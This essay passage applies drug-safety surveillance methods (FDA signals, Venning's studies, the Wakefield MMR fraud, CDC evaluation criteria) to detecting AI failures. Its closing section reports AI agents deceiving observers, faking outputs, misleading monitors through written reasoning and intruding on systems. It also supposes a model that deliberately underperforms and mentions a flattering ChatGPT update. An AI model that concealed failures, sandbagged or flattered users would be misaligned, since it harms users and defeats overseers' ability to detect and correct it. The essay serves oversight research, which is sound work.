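In practice, drug regulators mostly respond to safety signals with warnings. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 potential signals that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019. The agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of these (78%) led to action, nearly always including a change to the drug's label. Action doesn't show that a suspicion was right. The researchers found relevant published studies for 57 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and these studies supported the FDA's action in only 17 cases, though the agency may have had unpublished evidence. A label change is also a small enough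 step to be reasonable even when the suspicion has a good chance of being wrong.

Withdrawals take much longer. Between 1953 and 2013, regulators and manufacturers withdrew 462 medicines because of adverse reactions, and in 71% of cases the evidence consisted of case reports. The median delay between the first report of the reaction and the first withdrawal was six years. When doctors reported a reaction sooner after a drug's launch, the withdrawal did not follow any faster.

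Faster detection will achieve little if nobody is ready to act. An AI company could decide in advance who can restrict a model and on what evidence. For example, after three independent reports of the same irreversible harm, the person on duty might have to restrict the feature involved within a day and keep it restricted until staff have tried to reproduce the failure.

### How often early suspicions hold up

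To use thresholds like these, people need to know roughly how often first reports are right. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) followed up 52 first reports 18 years after four medical journals published them in 1963. Forty-seven were anecdotal, often describing a single patient, and 35 of those 47 (74%) were clearly correct.

In 28 of those 35, the original report was already convincing because the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, appeared immediately or where the drug was given, or could be expected from the drug's known pharmacology. Of the 19 reports without such evidence, researchers later verified only seven, so up to 12 (63%) may have been false alarms. The overall figure of 74% depends partly on Venning's own judgement of what was convincing.

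Some weak reports were correct and important. One of the seven linked the contraceptive pill to heart attacks. Researchers took seven years to verify the link, and doctors did not generally accept it until 13 years after the report.

Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, examined 18 important reactions that had proved real and found that the first alerts were almost always anecdotes. Regulators who ignored anecdotes would have been late to detect nearly all of these reactions. But because the study covered only real reactions, it can't show how many other anecdotes were false alarms.

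Often nobody finds out whether a suspected drug reaction is real. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) cites a 2006 study of 63 suspected reactions from published case reports. Almost six years after publication, researchers had not evaluated 52 of them (83%) in any detail, and controlled studies had supported only three. The 2024 paper examined 56 new suspected reactions from disproportionality analysis and found detailed confirmation of none. In one case, a later study of antiviral drugs found no link with poor birth outcomes.

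Most of these suspicions are untested, so we can't conclude that only 5% of the case reports, or none of the statistical signals, were right. Some of the newer suspicions were barely two years old when Loke and colleagues searched for follow-up studies.

AI investigators have less excuse than drug investigators for leaving suspicions untested, because rerunning a conversation takes hours. The medical equivalent is rechallenge, which Venning considered the most satisfactory evidence. A company could assign every serious suspicion to a named person, set a date for a verdict, and keep a public list of the results. After a few hundred verdicts, it could estimate p from its own results instead of relying on an estimate from drugs.

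### A false alarm about a vaccine

The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine shows how much damage a false alarm can do. In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 co-authors. The paper described 12 children and implied that the vaccine was linked to a "new syndrome" of autism and bowel disease.

Critics quickly pointed out that the series was small, had no comparison group, linked three common conditions and relied on parents' memories. Since most British children had the vaccine at about the age when parents first notice autism, a doctor could easily have found 12 such children even if the vaccine was harmless.

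The data were also false. The journalist Brian Deer compared the paper with the children's medical records, which became public during a disciplinary hearing. In *Wakefield's article linking MMR with autism was fraudulent* (Godlee, Smith and Marcovitch, 2011), the editors of the *British Medical Journal* reported that all 12 cases had been misrepresented or altered without disclosure. A solicitor preparing a lawsuit against the vaccine's maker had paid Wakefield hundreds of thousands of pounds, according to CIDRAP News' *Report says 1998 vaccine-autism study was fraud* (2011). *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, 12 years after publishing it.

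Disproving the link between the vaccine and autism took far more work than suggesting it. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, cites a single Danish study that followed 657,461 children and found no link, even in children at high risk.

Meanwhile, fewer parents vaccinated their children. In most of the UK, the share of two-year-olds who had received a first dose of the MMR vaccine fell to about 81% in 2003–4 and did not reach 90% again until 2011, according to *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom*. Health officials recommend 95%. In 2008 measles became endemic in England and Wales for the first time in 14 years, and large outbreaks followed in Merseyside and South Wales among children who had missed their doses.

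Measles has since returned elsewhere. Maxmen's *US Has Lost Measles Elimination Status, Global Health Authorities Say* (2026) reports more than 8,000 American cases and 13 deaths in two years. Many other things have discouraged vaccination since 1998, so nobody can say how many of these cases trace back to Wakefield.

The alarm also distorted the surveillance. Motta and Stecula (2021), in *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism*, counted reports of injuries after MMR in the American spontaneous reporting system. After Wakefield's paper appeared, the system received about 70 more reports a month. Yearly reports rose from under 2,000 to over 4,000 by 2004, while reports about another childhood vaccine showed no comparable jump. Wakefield's paper had prompted the extra reports, so they did not confirm its claim.

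In 1998 p was low, and avoiding the vaccine risked serious harm, including to other people's children. The sensible response was to investigate while continuing to vaccinate. AI investigators should likewise check the original records early. Anyone can edit a screenshot of a chatbot's reply, and competitors, investors and litigants may have reasons to do so. Developers could digitally sign every conversation that a user exports, so that outsiders could verify the text without relying on the company's word. Investigators should also note when any major news story appeared and give more weight to reports of events that people recorded before then.

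### Testing the surveillance

The CDC's *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, by German, Lee and colleagues, gives the standard criteria for judging a system like this. The table shows how an organiser could apply five of them to AI.

| Criterion | Question | Possible measure for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | What share of failures does the system detect? | Planted test cases; comparison of independent sources |
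| Predictive value | What share of its alarms are real? | Verdicts on every signal, including the dismissed ones |
| Timeliness | How long does each step take? | Dates of first occurrence, first report, signal and action |
| Representativeness | Do reports reflect everyone who uses the product? | Reports compared with usage by language, country and version |
| Acceptability | Will people and organisations take part? | Share of panel members who report; share of forms they complete; share of companies that join |

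Improving one of these often worsens another, and more sensitive systems usually raise more false alarms. In a separate framework for systems meant to detect outbreaks early, the CDC warns that investigating false alarms can be expensive.

Predictive value is the easiest to measure, but staff tend to check only the alarms they took seriously. If they dismiss 2,000 alerts a month, and a second team re-examines a random 100 of these and finds two real failures, the staff are probably dismissing about 40 real failures a month. A check like this might have shown OpenAI, before the alert of 27 June, how reliable its responders' explanations were.

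Representativeness is harder to judge. If Swahili speakers account for 5% of a chatbot's use and 1% of its complaints, the chatbot may work unusually well in Swahili, or the complaint form may exist only in English.

German and colleagues also list flexibility, which is how easily a system adapts to a new condition. For unprecedented failures, this may matter as much as the other five. The guidelines suggest judging it by how the system has handled a new demand in the past, so an organiser could measure how many days staff needed to add a category for the last new failure and recode the old reports.

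Finally, a system has to be worth its cost. In 1983, Kentucky spent $4,299 on staff and phone calls to ask for reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them. This found nine extra cases, and treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more, at about $614 per case prevented.

### Measuring what the system misses

Sensitivity is the most important criterion here and the hardest to measure, because nobody knows how many failures have gone undetected.

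One way to test the surveillance is to plant cases for it to find. Someone outside the surveillance team invents a failure, such as a chatbot that gives different prices to people with different surnames, and writes transcripts that contain it. The organiser adds these to the stored records without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers find 10 of 40 planted transcripts, the sensitivity is about 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 40%.

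The organiser can plant cases at other points too. An actor can phone the help desk with a strange complaint to test whether support staff pass it on. A planted report on the public form can test whether anyone reads the "other" box. Planting the same failure in English and Swahili would show whether the system treats the two languages alike. The organiser should keep a secret list of the planted cases so that staff can remove them from the statistics afterwards.

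Results from planted cases probably overstate how well the surveillance works. Someone had to imagine each planted failure, so the kinds that people find hardest to imagine are left out. AI models that review transcripts may also detect that a planted one is artificial. Real failures from another company, with the names changed, would make better test cases, as long as they are new to both the reviewers and the models the reviewers use.

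The other approach compares two sources that work independently. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose user complaints reveal 20 new failure modes in a year, a search of transcripts reveals 15, and six appear on both lists. The complaints caught 6 of the 15 failures that the search found, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all failures, the total is

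20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The two sources together found 29, so about 21 remain unknown.

This estimate is probably too low. Conspicuous failures are more likely to appear in both sources, which increases the overlap and makes the lists look more complete than they are. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither source could detect. Still, if two independent sources hardly overlap, the organiser can be fairly sure that together they are missing many failures.

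### How long detection takes

An organiser can also estimate the detection time before any failure occurs. The expected number of reports per week is

uses × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

Suppose people use a model a billion times a week, it fails in a new way once in ten million uses, users notice 20% of the failures, and they report 2% of those they notice. Then

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4

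If the organiser needs three reports to suspect a new failure, the third will arrive after 3/0.4 = 7.5 weeks on average. By then the model will have failed about 750 times. About one time in ten, the wait will exceed 13 weeks.

Now suppose the reports go to five bodies that do not share them, such as two developers' help desks, a regulator, a public database and a consumer group. If the reports are split evenly, each body receives 0.08 a week and waits an average of 37.5 weeks to collect three. The first of the five to collect three does so after about 16.5 weeks on average, by which time the model has failed about 1,650 times. Pooling the reports would therefore save about nine weeks compared with the first body to collect three, and 30 weeks compared with a particular body, such as the only one with the power to act.

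Doubling any of the four factors in the formula halves the wait, but some can rise further than others. The noticing rate can rise at most fivefold, from 20% to 100%. The reporting rate could in principle rise fiftyfold, from 2% to 100%, and raising it to 20% would cut the wait to about five days. Doctors report so few drug reactions that 2% may be close to what an organiser should expect without special effort.

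Searching transcripts adds a second source of reports. If staff review a random 1% of uses and recognise half of the failures they see, they will find 0.5 a week. Adding the complaints brings the total to 0.9 a week, and the wait falls to 3.3 weeks.

These estimates could be too optimistic. The organiser has to realise that the three reports describe the same failure, which is doubtful if staff have coded them in three different ways. The reports also have to describe three separate events. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* puts the share of duplicates in drug databases at typically below 5%. The share could be much higher for AI if hundreds of people forward the same screenshot, so reports should include a conversation ID.

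Waiting for several reports also doesn't work for very rare failures. If the model fails once in ten billion uses, three reports will take about 144 years to arrive. The organiser then has to rely on the harm being so striking that a single report is enough.

### Where the comparison with medicine is weakest

AI systems differ from drugs and diseases in at least three ways that could undermine these methods. They change quickly, can reach everyone at once, and may hide their failures.

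**Version turnover.** A developer may replace a model before enough reports arrive. If each version lasts six weeks, the example above has only about a 43% chance of producing three reports in that time. The failure can still matter after the version is replaced, because the next version often comes from similar training and may fail in the same way, and people the old version harmed may still need help.

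Developers can answer the objection better by keeping the old versions. Investigators can then pool reports across versions, rerun the reported conversation on each, and turn a confirmed failure into an evaluation that every later version must pass. This works well for developers, who have the old models, but outside investigators depend on the developer to keep them and grant access.

**Simultaneous exposure.** New drugs usually reach patients gradually, so early cases of harm can warn doctors before most patients have taken them. The OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached all users within about a day.

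This matters less than it seems to for detection itself. The number of failures before the third report is

3 / (0.20 × 0.02) = 750

however fast people use the model, because faster use brings the reports in sooner. The danger is in the time people need to respond. Suppose a failure occurs once in a thousand uses. With a billion uses a week, the third report arrives in about eight minutes, but if staff need a day to react, the model will fail another 143,000 times.

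Developers can release a new version to 1% of users first. The third report then arrives after about half a day, and a day's delay allows about 1,430 more failures. Developers can also restore the old version for everyone within hours, whereas a recalled drug may stay in people's bathroom cabinets for months.

A staged release has little value against rare failures, though. At 1% of normal use, collecting three reports of the one-in-ten-million failure would take more than 14 years. A staged release also cannot catch a harm that takes a year to appear, unless the developer keeps the other 99% of users waiting that long. Developers of open-weight models also have no good way to respond to a failure, since they can't recall downloaded copies.

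**Concealment.** Unlike a disease, an AI agent can deceive its observers on purpose. It can fake its outputs, and its written reasoning can mislead a monitor, as Anthropic found when it investigated the break-ins. If a model conceals a failure perfectly, the chance of noticing in the formula is zero, and no amount of additional use will produce a report.

The best response is to use records that the model cannot alter. Wakefield's paper misled its readers for years, and Deer exposed it by comparing it with hospital records. Similarly, Hugging Face found the agents' intrusion in its own logs, and the German wiki kept copies of posts that its moderator had deleted. Investigators can check an agent's reports against the records of banks, websites and other companies.

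This works only if the failure leaves a trace somewhere else. Suppose a model deliberately does slightly worse research than it could, or gives advice that is subtly against the user's interests. The user sees a plausible answer, no outside system records anything unusual, and nobody knows what the better answer would have been. Medical-style surveillance cannot detect such a failure. People would have to use other methods, such as examining the model's internal workings or giving it tasks whose best answers they already know.
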